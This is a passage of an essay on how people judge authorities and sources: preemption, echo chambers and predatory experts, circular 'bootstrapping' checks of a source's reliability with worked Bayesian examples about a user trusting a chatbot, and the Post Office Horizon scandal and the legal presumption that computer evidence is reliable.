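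Butzer recounts a related objection from Thomas Kelly. Two equally good experts could each warn listeners about the other, and a listener's beliefs would then depend on which expert they happened to meet first. Begby replied that warnings work best when the listener has well-founded trust in one expert and knows nothing about the other's credentials. Butzer answers that even then, learning of the disagreement should lower the listener's confidence, though perhaps only slightly.

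Butzer seems right about warnings that merely predict disagreement, but the pastor has also told Ruth why doctors would disagree with him whether or not he was right. Begby treats discrediting the source as a separate form of the tactic, and Butzer deliberately leaves it aside. If Ruth accepts the pastor's explanation, the news that doctors disagree need not lower her confidence. Whether she is justified in accepting it depends on whether her trust in him was rational to begin with. Butzer makes the same point about the tactic in general, but whether Ruth's trust is rational is the question in dispute.

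These warnings also weaken a safeguard in Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption. Their version lets Ruth use new evidence if she has reason to think the pastor ignored it, but once he has described the evidence in advance, she has reason to think he took it into account.

They also explain why Nguyen recommends different remedies for epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. People in a bubble lack other voices but have no particular reason to distrust them, so meeting an outsider can change their minds. In an echo chamber, insiders strengthen each other's distrust of outsiders by repeating the reasons for it, and that distrust leads them to dismiss outsiders' rebuttals.

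Nguyen warns that exposing members of an echo chamber to outside evidence may strengthen their loyalty. If a doctor tells Ruth that prayer does not cure the illness, as the pastor said doctors would, she may count this as a successful prediction. It would be a poor reason to trust the pastor more, since anyone could have predicted it. Butzer calls it absurd to trust a passerby more for correctly predicting that others will disagree. But Ruth already trusts the pastor, and she may not notice how easy the prediction was.

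### The predatory expert

A bad authority can also be highly competent. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises this problem against both the original and modified versions of preemption. Predatory experts use their authority to cover up abuse within their own field. Her main example is Larry Nassar, a team doctor for USA Gymnastics for almost two decades, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women while claiming to treat them. He was a trained physician, so a test of his medical knowledge would probably not have exposed him.

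Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* reconstructs the argument with a similar case. A patient objects to what her doctor is doing, and he assures her that it is standard practice. Whether it is standard practice is a medical question, so on the preemption view his assurance seems to displace her reasons for doubting him. Lackey holds that any view with this consequence must be wrong.

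Hexsel, who defends a narrow form of preemption, first replies that it applies only when a layperson finds out what an authority believes. A lying doctor does not reveal his beliefs, so the patient has no duty to defer to what he says. Hexsel concedes that this reply may be "too easy", and it does not help a patient who cannot tell that her doctor is lying.

Hexsel next replies that if the abuse begins before the doctor gives his assurance, the patient already has reason to doubt the doctor's sincerity. If the assurance comes first, Hexsel suggests, she can still reason that the doctor would say the same thing whether or not he was abusing her, so his saying it is no evidence that he isn't. This reasoning requires only logic and common knowledge about how abusers behave, and the doctor's medical authority therefore cannot displace it.

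Hexsel is right that a doctor's assurance that a procedure is standard is worth little. But honest doctors give the same assurance, so any patient could reason this way. If this reasoning always allowed patients to rely on their own medical judgment, preemption would apply to far fewer cases than its defenders want. If it allows this only when a patient has a particular reason for suspicion, that reason will often concern the procedure itself, which the doctor has already explained as medically necessary.

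The opinions of other people may not help either. Jäger notes in *False Authorities* (2024) that coaches and colleagues who thought highly of Nassar regularly sent him patients. One of those patients told the court that Nassar had also deceived her mother, who attended all her appointments while she was a minor. Grundmann would let a patient use other people's opinions against her doctor, but in this case those opinions supported Nassar.

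Jäger argues that Nassar was a genuine expert but a false authority for the patients he deceived, because they wanted true beliefs about their treatment and he systematically gave them false ones. Jäger therefore adds to his definition of authority the condition that the source must reliably use its abilities to help the person. This condition explains why Nassar was a false authority, but it would not have helped a patient recognize that he was one. Jäger considers the patients' trust natural and well justified, given Nassar's position.

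Weighing evidence against an authority can give a person reason to check, even when the authority is probably honest. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an abusive doctor, and a certain kind of unease is twenty times as likely with an abusive doctor as with an honest one. A patient who feels this unease and weighs it correctly will raise her estimate of the chance that her doctor is abusive from 0.1% to about 2%. That is far too low to conclude that he is abusive, but it can justify asking another doctor about the procedure. If she lets her doctor's assurance cancel this evidence, her estimate stays at 0.1% and she has no new reason to ask.

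### Does weighing the evidence solve the problem?

Lackey illustrates her view of experts as advisers with a trial. Jurors hear experts for the prosecution and the defense, then reach a verdict on all the evidence instead of simply adopting one expert's conclusion. Lackey thinks this approach avoids her objections to preemption, because people can reject an outrageous claim when their background evidence outweighs it, and a cult's beliefs are only as rational as the evidence for them.

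Lackey also thinks that an expert should be able to answer questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who gave her the diagnosis but not the grounds for it. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey argues that she should not flatly assert it, because she could not respond if the patient challenged it. Jäger has similarly proposed a "Socratic" authority whose central aim is to help people understand. Explanations are valuable because a person can take them to somebody else, who may find any mistakes.

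According to Lackey, laypeople who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better or is more open-minded. This seems weak protection against a bad authority, who may have all these qualities. One of Nassar's patients said he had seemed "like a knight in shining armor". Lackey also requires advisers to be reliable, but laypeople often cannot measure that.

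Some laypeople also know too little to weigh anything except the expert's credentials. Lackey gives the example of someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue and has no framework for evaluating the answer. She replies that this person can still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, which may make the scientist's word almost decisive. Her account of how the person weighs evidence is fair, but in practice they will believe whatever the scientist tells them, just as they would under preemption, so they are no better protected if the scientist is bad.

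The total evidence view does better when people have evidence of their own, provided that the authority has not also taught them how to interpret it. Suppose Ruth is 95% confident in the pastor's claim about women, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then gets to know five good women. If each one halves the odds, her confidence will fall to about 37%. If she instead lets the pastor's word preempt this evidence, because she assumes he has already considered such women, she will remain at 95%.

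But suppose the pastor has also taught her that women who seem good are usually just seeking approval. She might then divide the odds by only 1.1 for each woman. Five women would leave her at about 92%, and it would take 31 to bring her below even odds. Ruth weighs all her evidence in both cases, but in the second she relies on the pastor to tell her how much each piece should count.

She is still somewhat better off than if she had preempted the evidence, because her confidence is slowly falling. She also has a reason to remember the women she has met. If she ever stops trusting the pastor, she can draw on those memories, so her loss will be less complete than the catastrophe Lackey describes.

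A defender of the total evidence view can add that Ruth has weighed her evidence badly. She should not count the pastor's teachings about women as independent support for his claim about them, just as nobody should count a second copy of a newspaper as a second source. This is correct, but to do this Ruth would have to know which of her beliefs came from the pastor, and there are so many that setting them aside would leave her little to reason with. Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may require a "radical rebooting" of a person's beliefs, and doubts that people can reasonably expect this of one another. Anna is in a better position because she lived for years without the chatbot and still has a cousin who is a dietitian.

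## Can a source's record be checked by trusting the source?

Anna tested her chatbot against beliefs that had mostly come from it. The epistemologist Jonathan Vogel published a simpler version of her mistake in 2000. Roxanne's fuel gauge works well, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either good or bad. On Monday she sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes, because of the reading, that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday it reads a quarter full, and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013), she continues for ten days, credits the gauge with a flawless record, and infers that it is reliable.

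This is called bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable from premises obtained by trusting it. Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard to say which step was wrong. Her eyesight and the gauge are both good. Each day's conclusion follows from her two beliefs, and ten correct readings would normally be fair evidence of reliability. Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every process Roxanne uses is reliable, so the theory seems to imply that her conclusion is justified.

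In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then reach her conclusion from a single reading, so the problem does not come from her generalization from ten days.

### A test that could not fail

Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a no-lose investigation. Roxanne starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She can foresee that nothing she observes will count against that belief, because she will conclude that every reading matches the tank. If her procedure could justify the belief whenever the gauge is reliable, she could gain support for it without risking any evidence against it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows this.

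He illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumor is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is false. After a long evening of stories, the king has no better idea whether the rumor is true, even if every story was.

The same point holds in terms of probability. Suppose Roxanne initially thinks her gauge is as likely to be good as broken. Her procedure will produce ten matches in either case, so the matches should leave her confidence that the gauge is good at 50%. Now suppose she checks the gauge against a dipstick, which would agree with a good gauge on 90% of days and a broken one on 30%. Three agreements in a row would raise her confidence from 50% to about 96%, while a disagreement on the first day would lower it to 12.5%.

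Titelbaum complains that philosophers seldom explain what makes a dipstick "independent" of the gauge. The arithmetic suggests that an independent dipstick must be able to disagree with the gauge, and must be more likely to do so if the gauge is broken. A dipstick would fail this requirement if someone had copied its level marks from the gauge.

Anna's test was better than Roxanne's in one respect, because some of Anna's beliefs came from sources other than the chatbot and could have revealed its errors. But Roxanne could find the flaw in her own test by thinking about it, while Anna couldn't because she had forgotten where her beliefs came from.

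A person can also ask a source directly whether it is reliable. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and the stranger says yes. All knights and knaves would say yes, as would half the fools. If the three types are equally common, Raymond should now think the stranger is 40% likely to be a knight and 40% likely to be a knave. Asking a chatbot whether its medical answers are accurate is little more informative.

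Barnett argues that there is no special problem with consulting a source about its own reliability. In his view, Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the reading without any prior reason to think the gauge reliable. He thinks philosophers who excuse that first belief will find it difficult to explain where she goes wrong later. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly remain undecided about whether the reading is correct. His argument is persuasive for gauges, but requiring a prior reason to trust any source is demanding, since small children believe their parents long before they could have any evidence of their parents' reliability.

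### Alston's defense of circular arguments

The philosopher William Alston named this kind of circularity. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he imagines someone trying to show that the senses are reliable by collecting a large sample of sense-based beliefs and finding that 97% are true. One belief is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check it, someone has to look. A camera would not help, because someone would have to look at the photograph.

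An argument is epistemically circular if a person has to rely on its conclusion to accept its premises. The argument that the senses are reliable is not logically circular, because its premises mention only things like goldfinches and don't state that the senses are reliable. But anyone who accepts those premises is already trusting the senses in practice.

Alston argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose people may believe what they see, unless they have reason to doubt it, without first justifying the belief that sight is reliable. Then the premises about goldfinches are justified and can support the conclusion. Alston thought it arbitrary to also require a justified belief that sight is reliable. If seeing a goldfinch is not enough without that belief, one could equally ask why the two together are enough, demand a further belief about them, and so on without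 end.

Alston conceded that the argument could not persuade anyone who seriously doubted the senses, because that person would reject the premises too. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he made the more damaging concession that a crystal ball's record could support its reliability in the same way, if crystal balls were in fact reliable. He compared this to being offered "a stone instead of bread", since people who ask whether a source is reliable want to distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as "surprisingly divided".

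The second concession matters more than the defense to someone choosing whether to rely on a source. Suppose Alston is right that Anna's beliefs about the chatbot would be justified if it were reliable. She would still have no way to tell whether it was, and her reasoning would feel the same to her either way.

### Easy knowledge and the reply from the senses

Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses a case in which Cohen's son wonders whether a table that looks red might be a white table under red lights. Cohen could answer that the table is red, that a red table is not a white table under red lights, and that the boy therefore need not worry. The reasoning is valid, but it does nothing to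 address the worry. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, leads to circular reasoning. People usually check a source's reliability by comparing some of its answers with another source, whose reliability they must also know first. They have a limited number of sources, so they eventually have to reuse one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this with the ancient problem of the criterion and concludes that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. James Van Cleve has argued that philosophers must either tolerate some bootstrapping or accept that people know almost nothing.

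Defenders of bootstrapping can therefore reply that everyone relies on the senses, even though nobody can test the senses without using them. If that is acceptable, why shouldn't Roxanne use the gauge to test the gauge? *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks more generally why people can't use a legitimate method to certify that same method.

One answer is that Roxanne has other ways to check her fuel gauge. Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He thinks sense perception, memory and reasoning plausibly qualify. A fuel gauge does not, because Roxanne could use a dipstick or drive until the car stopped. Everyone has to trust basic sources, but that doesn't justify Roxanne in trusting a gauge without an independent check. Nor does it justify Anna in trusting the chatbot that way, since her cousin can answer questions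 about food without its help. The comparison with basic sources has more force on what Nguyen calls cognitive islands, where there may be no outside test.

Another answer is that the senses can fail their own tests. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a person who expects a step where there is none soon finds out. According to the encyclopedia, Alvin Goldman suggests that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. Unlike Roxanne's gauge, the senses have therefore passed tests that they might have failed, even though people had to use the senses to run them.

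Some checks that rely on one source alone are therefore worth making. Anna could ask the chatbot the same question in five different ways, and if the answers contradicted each other, she would know that at least one was false. Such checks can catch random errors but will miss a mistake that the source makes every time. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues against rejecting all reasoning like Roxanne's and holds that fairly modest restrictions would block her conclusion. A natural restriction is that the source must have been able to fail the test.

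### Scoring a source against results or against beliefs

Most people reason less crudely than Roxanne. They trust a source to some degree and adjust that trust as its answers come in. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two ways of doing this.

Outcome-based updating scores a source against known results. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a new pregnancy test. Its maker tries it on many women, waits to see which are pregnant, and counts how often the test was right. Scoring an AI model against an answer key works the same way. The method needs repeated events whose outcomes somebody can observe, so a jury cannot use it to decide whether to believe the only witness to a murder, whom it will hear once.

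Belief-based updating means judging a source by how well its claims fit what the user already believes. If a stranger claims that the Earth is flat, a listener who updates this way becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger. This seems sensible, and several philosophers have defended it as rational. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople do something like it. Anna does it whenever she trusts the chatbot more for agreeing with her.

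They compare two mathematical models of belief-based updating. In one, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers are unrelated to the truth. The user doesn't know which it is and uses its answers to work out the probability that it is reliable. If the source says yes, then no, then yes to the same question, it can't be perfectly reliable, so trust falls to zero and the user's belief returns to where it started.

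In this model, consistent answers greatly increase a user's trust in the source. Suppose a user is 70% confident of some claim and thinks the source is equally likely to be perfect or random. After the source has affirmed the claim three times, the user should be about 85% confident that it is perfect and 95% confident of the claim, because a random source has only a one-in-eight chance of affirming the claim three times in a row. That inference is sound if bad sources are random, but a useless source can also be perfectly consistent, like a gauge stuck on "full".

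Erik Olsson's model, from 2011, allows for worse sources. Reliability can take any value from 1, for a source that is always right, through 0.5, for a coin toss, down to 0, for a source that is always wrong. The user spreads probability over these values. If *m* is the average reliability that the user expects, then hearing the source affirm a claim H changes the user's belief as follows:

new P(H) = *m* × P(H) ÷ [*m* × P(H) + (1 − *m*) × (1 − P(H))]

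At the same time, the user multiplies the weight on each possible reliability *x* by *x* × P(H) + (1 − *x*) × (1 − P(H)), then rescales the weights to add up to one. This shifts weight toward high reliability when the source agrees with the user's belief and toward low reliability when it disagrees.

The more important difference is in how people have used the two models. Bovens and Hartmann put all of a source's reports into a single calculation, which Merdes and colleagues call global updating. Olsson used his model to simulate whole networks of people. To keep the computation manageable, he had each person update after every report and carry forward only the new levels of belief and trust, which Merdes and colleagues call local updating.

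### Three answers to the same question

Suppose Anna is 70% confident that eggs are harmless to her heart. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or bad (wrong 90% of the time). Her trust is the probability she gives to its being good. She asks about eggs three times, and each time the chatbot answers that they are harmless. Assume, in the chatbot's favor, that its errors on different occasions are unrelated.

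Before she asks, there are four possibilities. The chatbot is good and eggs are harmless (35%), it is bad and eggs are harmless (35%), it is good and eggs are harmful (15%), or it is bad and eggs are harmful (15%). An exact calculation multiplies each of these by the probability that the chatbot would answer "harmless" in that case, then rescales the results to total 100%. After one answer, the probabilities become 63%, 7%, 3% and 27%, in the same order. Her trust in the chatbot is the total for the two cases in which it is good, 66%, and her belief that eggs are harmless is the total for the two cases in which they are, 70%, as before.

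Further answers change little. The chatbot would keep saying "harmless" whether it is good and eggs are harmless or it is bad and eggs are harmful, so the odds between these two possibilities stay at 70 to 30. Anna's trust in the chatbot can approach 70% but never pass it, because she has no better evidence for the chatbot than her own opinion about eggs.

Now suppose Anna updates her trust and her belief separately, and remembers only the two resulting numbers:

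| Answers so far | Trust (exact) | Belief (exact) | Trust (separate) | Belief (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 66% | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 91% | 92% |

A fourth answer would take both her trust in the chatbot and her belief about eggs to 98%, even though everything she has learned about eggs came from the chatbot and she has judged its reliability only by whether it agrees with her about them.

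The two methods first differ at the second answer. Anna's trust has risen to 66%, but only because she thinks eggs are probably harmless. If they are harmful, the chatbot has already been wrong once and is probably bad, so it will probably be wrong again. The probability of a second "harmless" is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) whether eggs are harmful or not, so an exact user sees that the second answer is no evidence about eggs.

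When Anna updates separately, she has forgotten why her trust rose. She treats the chatbot as 66% likely to be good whether or not eggs are harmless, so she calculates that a second "harmless" answer is about 63% likely if they are harmless and 37% likely if they are not. The answer now looks like evidence, and her belief rises to 80%.

She has counted the first answer twice. It raised her trust because it matched her belief, and the extra trust then raised her belief, as though the chatbot had earned that trust on some other question. She does the same with each later answer, using it to raise both numbers and then using each number to support the other. After the first answer, the probability that the chatbot is bad and eggs are harmful was 27%. By keeping only the total probability of each claim and treating the two as unrelated, she cut it to about 10% (0.34 × 0.30) without any new evidence.

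Olsson's model makes the same separation. If the only possible reliabilities are 90% and 10%, his two equations give exactly the trust that Anna reaches by updating separately: 66%, 79%, then 91%. The equation for belief uses only the average reliability, and the equation for reliability uses only the current belief, so neither accounts for how the two depend on each other. The same fault appears when reliability can take any value. Merdes and colleagues start their simulated users with trust spread smoothly over all reliabilities and averaging two-thirds. If such a user begins undecided about a claim and hears the source affirm it five times, an exact calculation gives a belief of 86%, while Olsson's equations give 99%.

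Merdes and colleagues recognize this and describe such users as naive Bayesians. The Bovens–Hartmann model has the same fault if its users update after each report and keep only the totals. Merdes and colleagues also object to the exact method, because it requires a user to remember every past report and redo the whole calculation whenever a new one arrives, which they consider unrealistic. They add that the user's initial trust continues to affect the result however many reports come in, so the user cannot really be said to learn how reliable the source is.

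The practical objection is serious. The other objection seems weaker in Anna's case, because three answers about eggs contain no information that could separate the two remaining stories, and any method that separated them would rely on information that isn't there. What she does learn can also affect other questions. If she were undecided about coffee and had an exact user's 70% trust in the chatbot, its next answer would raise her belief in that answer to 66%.

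Agreement across different questions is better evidence. Suppose Anna has opinions on eggs, coffee and butter, each 70% likely to be right, and she formed them without the chatbot. If it agrees with her on all three, her trust should rise from 50% to 66%, then 79%, then 88%. Belief-based updating works here because her opinions are weak independent checks, but it stops working as the chatbot becomes the source of those opinions.

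### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether a naive method might still work well enough in practice. Each simulated user received ten reports about one claim from one source. The researchers tried 21 levels of source reliability, from always wrong to always right, and 21 base rates (how often the claim was true). They ran each combination a thousand times and measured the squared distance between the user's final belief and the truth. Some users updated their trust by Olsson's equations and others by a step-by-step version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. A comparison group assumed that every source was right 66% of the time and never revised that assumption.

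When users began undecided about the claim, the two models gave almost identical results, and neither did much better than never revising trust. None of the users coped with sources that were usually wrong, although Olsson's model was designed to represent such sources. A user who starts with mild trust and repeatedly hears the same false claim cannot tell it from a true one.

Merdes and colleagues then told the users the true base rate. This helped Olsson's users judge their sources, especially when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false, and they also did better with sources that were usually wrong. But their beliefs about the claim improved only modestly. With highly reliable sources and extreme base rates, they did worse than the users who never revised their trust, because their expectations were so strong that they practically ignored the source's reports. Merdes and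 colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem when there are no past results to score a source against.

Updating on belief can also drive people apart. Suppose Anna's neighbor is only 30% confident that eggs are harmless, hears the same three answers from the same chatbot, and updates separately as Anna does. His trust in the chatbot falls to 9%. Because he thinks it is probably wrong, each new "harmless" makes him more confident that eggs are harmful. Both want the truth and heard the same answers, yet Anna ends up 92% confident that eggs are harmless and her neighbor about 8.5%. With exact calculations, they would have stayed at 70% and 30%.

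von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, found this pattern in simulated networks of 50 people. Those who revised their trust and talked to each other approached the truth faster at first, but some groups then settled permanently into opposed camps, with each side treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. A person who never revised their trust and never talked to anyone learned slowly but would eventually reach the truth, as long as the source was right more often than not.

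In their later simulations, Hahn and colleagues called a population polarized if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Isolated people with fixed trust never polarized. Belief-based updating produced some polarization even among people who did not communicate. Communication produced more, and combining the two could produce more than the sum of their separate effects, particularly in larger networks. The simulations covered one claim at a time and used simplified people who treated all their sources as independent, so they show what belief-based updating can do but don't measure how much real disagreement it causes.

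Exact calculation wouldn't remove every effect of this type. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model a person who reasons by Bayes' rule but is unsure whether a source works as described. For example, an email from a work acquaintance asking for money is so unlikely that its recipient suspects a scam. Surprising messages lower trust in whoever sent them, and they prove that this leads to a form of confirmation bias. It is therefore rational to discount unwelcome news to some extent, which makes it harder to tell when a person discounts it too much.

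### What one outside answer can do

Suppose Anna has updated separately, trusts the chatbot at 91%, and then learns from a large clinical trial that eggs are harmful after all. If she scores this as one wrong answer, she should divide her odds by nine, because a bad chatbot is nine times as likely as a good one to get an answer wrong. Her odds were about 10.6 to 1, so they fall to about 1.2 to 1, or a trust of 54%. If she later finds that the chatbot was also wrong about coffee, her trust falls to 12%, which is lower than it was before the chatbot agreed with her.

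An exact user would remember that the chatbot had given the same answer three times and would now count three errors, so her trust would fall more sharply, from 70% to about 0.1%. If Anna went back and scored all three answers, she would end at about 1%. Her trust stayed at 54% because she remembered only her level of trust, not the answers it was based on.

If the trial had found eggs harmless, that one correct answer would have raised Anna's trust in the chatbot from 91% to 99%. This time the increase would have been justified, because the trial could have shown that the chatbot was wrong.

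Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based updating treats the outcomes as certain, and that one may ask what justifies this certainty. Even with a pregnancy test, nobody observes the pregnancy itself, only a growing belly and later a baby. If every check needed a further check, Anna would face the problem of the criterion again.

But a check doesn't have to be certain to be useful. Suppose that instead of reading about a trial, Anna asks her cousin, the dietitian, who is right 90% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the chatbot's. The cousin says that eggs are harmful. If Anna has calculated exactly, this opinion lowers her trust in the chatbot from 70% to 21%, because the chatbot's three answers left two possible explanations and the cousin's opinion favors one of them by nine to one. The cousin's opinion would be far less useful if she had looked the answer up in the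 same chatbot.

Anna can benefit in this way only if she has kept track of how her trust and her belief depend on each other. Olsson's equations revise trust in a source only when that source reports. If Anna follows them, her cousin's answer will lower her confidence that eggs are harmless from 92% to 54%, but her trust in the chatbot will stay at 91%.

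## What happened when people could not challenge what a computer said?

Anna could correct her trust in the chatbot once she got a good answer from another source. The people who ran Britain's post offices also needed an independent way to check their accounting software, but for about twenty years the organization that prosecuted many of them controlled most of the evidence they could have used.

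### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most of its branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash, and if there was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

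A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money, that somebody had made a mistake at the counter, or that Horizon's figure was wrong. If Horizon recorded a customer's £500 deposit twice, the branch would appear to be £500 short although no money was missing. The Post Office seldom took this possibility seriously. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls on an unreliable system as "an incontrovertible loss" and had proceeded as if defendants had to prove otherwise.

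Defendants had little evidence to prove that Horizon was wrong. A subpostmaster could print some reports of recent transactions, but Fujitsu kept the full records and the logs of known faults. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for a branch's records and often didn't. Horizon also had no button for disputing a figure. To start trading in the next period, a subpostmaster had to make up any shortfall or accept it as a debt. Some entered false cash totals so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting. In each case, the branch's accounts then matched Horizon's and no longer showed the discrepancy that might have exposed a fault.

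Many subpostmasters who called the helpline recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. This was untrue, but they would have struggled to find that out by asking around. The first fault listed in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), the "receipts and payments mismatch", affected about sixty branches in 2010, when the Post Office had about 12,000. A subpostmaster with this fault could have called a hundred colleagues and probably found no more than one who had seen it. It would have been natural for her to conclude that she or her staff had done something wrong.

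### How convictions became evidence for Horizon

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he represented himself. In *Post Office v Castleton* (2007), the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He could not, and the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. The order to pay the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him. The Post Office now had a High Court finding in Horizon's favor that rested largely on Castleton's inability to examine the system.

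In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, after a Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system. Around that time, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss the receipts and payments mismatch. Their notes warned that news of it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for other discrepancies. Misra's jury did not hear about the mismatch. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

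The Post Office treated its convictions as a track record for Horizon, but they could support Horizon only if a false shortfall would sometimes have led to an acquittal. Suppose defendants had been able to get the full records, and the records would have exposed a false shortfall half the time. If all the shortfalls were false, the chance of ten convictions in a row would be about one in a thousand, so ten convictions would be strong evidence for Horizon. But if no defendant can get the records, ten convictions are likely whether Horizon is right or wrong. This is the same bootstrapping as Roxanne's with her fuel gauge, except that the convictions came from a court, which made them look like independent evidence.

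Horizon received even less scrutiny when defendants pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Post Office's own investigator had reported finding no evidence that she had stolen anything.

The rise in convictions might have raised suspicion. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* gives an average of six convictions of subpostmasters or staff a year from 1991 until Horizon arrived. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, or more than fifty a year. The two counts may not cover exactly the same prosecutors, but that difference could not explain such a large increase. Someone who trusted Horizon could still have welcomed the increase, because they would expect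 a better accounting system to catch more thieves.

A system can be right almost all the time and still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and Horizon creates a serious false shortfall in one set out of 3,000, or 48 a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another six a year, as the earlier convictions might suggest, then 48 of the 54 serious shortfalls (89%) are false, although Horizon is right about 99.97% of the accounts. In this example, the Post Office could truthfully have told each defendant that Horizon rarely made mistakes.

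### The presumption that computers work

English law once required the prosecution to show that computer evidence was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), allowed a computer's document into evidence only if two things were shown. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been operating properly at all material times, apart from any faults that did not affect the document.

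In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, asked prosecutors whether this rule should be repealed. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office's criminal law division called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Horizon's errors often fit neither description, because the false shortfalls they produced looked exactly like theft.

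Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and in 2000 a common-law presumption replaced section 69. Courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was not. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to trigger this duty, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's logs. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a submission to the ministry, Mason (2025) argues that computer scientists do not accept a general presumption that software is reliable.

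It is less clear that section 69 would have saved the subpostmasters from conviction. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills, so a Fujitsu employee could presumably have vouched for Horizon, as one effectively did at Misra's trial. Section 69 would at least have obliged the Post Office to address Horizon's reliability in every contested case, even when the defendant didn't think to ask about it. For a defendant who did ask, the fault logs would probably have been more useful than either rule.

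Some judges were also unwilling to hear the argument. Lord Beamish, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office program called Capture and defended herself in court. He said that she told the judge why she believed the computer was wrong, and the judge dismissed the idea without considering it. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) reproduces the speech.

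Two successive governments had argued for keeping the presumption because almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and requiring proof of reliability would slow them all. In the same debate, in February 2026, Baroness Kidron replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, it matters all the more that people can contest it. The Ministry of Justice had already suggested a compromise in January 2025, when it asked for evidence on whether new rules might cover what software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI, but not what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This would meet much of the objection about delay, though a case that depends on accounting software would still need somebody able to examine the software.

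The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and as of September 2026 its page showed no outcome. Meanwhile, peers proposed bringing section 69 back, then proposed abolishing the presumption and admitting computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew the second proposal on March 10, after the minister offered to work through court rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India all place stricter conditions on computer evidence and that their criminal courts have not "ground to a halt".

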